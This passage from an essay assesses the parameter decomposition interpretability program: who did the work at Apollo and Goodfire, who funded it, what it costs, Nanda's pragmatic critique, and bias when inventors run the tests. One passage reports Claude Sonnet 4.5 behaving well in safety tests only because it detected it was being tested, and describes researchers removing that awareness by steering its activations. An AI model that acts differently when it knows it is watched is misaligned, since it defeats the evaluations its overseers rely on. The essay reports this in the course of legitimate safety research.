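Meanwhile, Apollo was turning towards evaluations. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), published the month before APD, calls Apollo "an evaluation organization". Apollo had just tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and planned more such work in 2025. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone agreed Apollo should focus more on evaluations, which left the interpretability team "a bit in the lurch". Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq moved to Goodfire. Sharkey had already introduced two of the company's founders, Eric Ho and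 Tom McGrath, to each other. Apollo's plans for 2026, listed in Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), include research on scheming, a product for monitoring coding agents, and governance, but not interpretability.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, the other two APD authors, did not move, and the three who did wrote SPD by themselves. VPD has eight authors. Oliver Clive-Griffin joined the three at Goodfire, Linda Linsefors worked independently, and Bart Bussmann, Nathan Hu and Michael Ivanitskiy came through MATS, a program that pairs researchers with mentors in AI safety. According to the statement of contributions by Bushnaq and colleagues, Hu came up with masking only a random selection of matrices at each step, Ivanitskiy developed the grouping procedure, and Bussmann ran the comparisons with transcoders. This help allowed the small core team to test more than it could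 have alone.

### Who paid for the work

Philanthropic foundations funded Apollo when the team developed APD, so commercial interest can't explain why the program began, though it may help explain why it continued. Apollo has since announced that it is becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

Goodfire is funded by venture capital. It raised $50 million in April 2025, six months after an initial $7 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. Anthropic is also behind much of the rival research program, including attribution graphs, which its researchers developed. In February 2026, Goodfire announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in *Understanding, Learning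 From, and Designing AI*. Linda Linsefors had a separate grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

When the host of The Cognitive Revolution suggested that private money for compute had made Goodfire more attractive, Sharkey agreed. Decomposing the 67M model was not very expensive, however. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For the importance network's 540 million parameters and 13 billion tokens, that is about $4\times10^{19}$ operations, twice what it took to train the 67M model. A single data-center chip that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need a little over a day. Running the model under masks adds to this, and the team tried many versions. Decomposing larger models would cost much more. If everything grew in proportion to the model and the number of tokens stayed the same, training the importance network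 for a model with 8 billion parameters would take that chip about five months.

Goodfire sells customers access to a platform for understanding, reshaping and monitoring models. A reliable way to edit weights by hand would suit that business well, which gives the company a reason to present its editing experiments favorably, though it does not depend on them. Goodfire's *Research* page listed 36 items in June 2026. Judging by their titles, three concern parameter decomposition, and two of those describe the same paper. Some of the others are about sparse autoencoders. The February announcement showcased a halving of one model's hallucinations and a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, both from other projects. Goodfire is dividing its labor among approaches, much as Kitcher recommended, and parameter decomposition is one of its smaller investments.

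The news of late 2026 is strong evidence of Goodfire's value but offers little evidence about parameter decomposition. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI was interested in buying the company. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who did not co-author the APD, SPD or VPD papers. Goodfire turned the offer down, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

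Apollo and Goodfire, the team's former and current employers, are now both working inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names them among four outside organizations that will assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internals of models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could let Goodfire try parameter decomposition on a frontier model, but the project description Mowshowitz quotes does not mention the method.

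### The opposite bet

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, drew a different conclusion from the same problems with dictionaries. In his late 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued that the field should stop aiming for near-complete understanding of networks and work on problems where researchers can measure whether they have helped.

Nanda's favorite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehavior in one set of safety tests, but only because it had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference from the activations, the model seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, and the evaluations became informative again. The method is one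 of the simplest in interpretability, and Nanda says the ambitious work on reverse engineering contributed nothing to it.

The second reason is the team's own experience. The team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well dictionaries reconstruct a model, and Nanda doubts that it learned much. It learned more once it asked what dictionaries were good for. They were useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Nanda adds that researchers can very easily fool themselves without an objective task to check against.

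Nanda's third reason is that models have improved. Researchers can now directly study behavior such as a model recognizing that it is being tested, which they couldn't do a year earlier, so they have less need to build general tools in advance.

Nanda's team also sets a deadline, which Lakatos refused to do. Its members explore freely for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they haven't, they try another approach or another problem.

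Much of this applies to parameter decomposition. Counting the parts needed per token and measuring the damage is the same kind of exercise from which Nanda's team learned so little in early 2024. The editing experiments are closer to what Nanda asks for, since they have a measurable goal and, in two cases, a comparison with LoRA. But the behavior to change was specified beforehand, and simpler methods beat dictionaries on tasks of that kind. Problems where nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a model are more promising, but parameter decomposition does not seem to have been seriously tested on them.

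But a two-week deadline would probably have ended the program, since SPD came five months after APD and VPD took almost another year. Stopping quickly is a good policy for a team with many promising alternatives, and the field loses little if somebody else keeps going. On Kitcher's argument, Nanda can be right about how that team should spend its time without Sharkey being wrong to continue. They do disagree about whether a detailed account of a network's mechanisms will ever be worth the effort, and no experiment on a 67-million-parameter model can settle that.

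### When the inventors run the tests

Most of the favorable evidence comes from people who invented the method or, like Christensen and Smith, worked with its inventors. Even Bussmann's comparisons with transcoders had input from Sharkey. Inventors know which settings work and have reasons to keep trying until something succeeds, so their results can favor the method even if nobody cheated.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much to discount such evidence. It assumes a 25% chance that a method finds real mechanisms. If it does, it would pass a test 90% of the time, whoever runs the test. If it doesn't, it would pass 30% of its inventors' tests but only 5% of an outsider's.

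| Result | Chance after the inventors' test | Chance after an outsider's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 50% | 86% |
| Fail | 5% | 3% |

A success means much less when the inventors report it, but a failure means almost as much. The low agreement between VPD's runs therefore deserves close to full weight, and Sharkey was responsible for that analysis. The favorable comparisons with transcoders deserve a considerable discount. (The calculation assumes that the inventors publish their failures, and readers can't check how many they left out.)

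Outsiders' failures can also mislead. Cao and colleagues' poor results for VPD may be an example, since they trained it themselves. If a sound method has an even chance of failing in the hands of people new to it, a failure lowers the 25% only to 15%. The best remedy is for both sides to agree on a decomposition before they test it. They have had some contact already. Bushnaq and colleagues thank Chris Olah for a long correspondence about how subcomponents interact, and Emmanuel Ameisen and Harish Kamath, who helped to develop attribution graphs, for detailed technical discussions. Such discussions can catch mistakes, but they don't show that outsiders can replicate the results.

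### The bet then and now

I think the decision was reasonable given what was known in January 2025. The team had tried to repair dictionaries and knew where they failed. It also had a list of specific changes to make to APD, several of which became SPD. The team had only five people, and much larger groups were working on dictionaries, so the field lost very little by their working on something else, even if parameter decomposition was unlikely to succeed. It was just as reasonable for Apollo to stop, because its purpose was to detect deception in the most capable models and the method was nowhere near usable for that.

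The case for pursuing the program is stronger now that it has a rate of progress to judge it by. In 16 months the method went from decomposing a network with five inputs to decomposing a language model. The program's plans have also continued to lead to new work. Bushnaq and colleagues had listed the idea behind tPD as future work, and tPD followed within three months. But fast progress from a very low start is common, and the team's published decompositions of whole language models seem to stop at 67 million parameters. This record does not justify accepting the program in Laudan's sense, which would require parameter decomposition to have solved more of the important problems than dictionaries have.

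The program's members do not seem to have said what would make them give up. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to reveal "unforeseen pathologies" that call for further revisions. That is a sensible attitude for people pursuing a program, but it doesn't answer Feyerabend's objection. They could answer it for their own case by setting a date and a result, even though the date would be arbitrary, as Nanda's two weeks is. For instance, they might say they will stop if, by the end of 2028, they can't decompose a billion-parameter model so that two runs lead to the same predictions about which edits will work.
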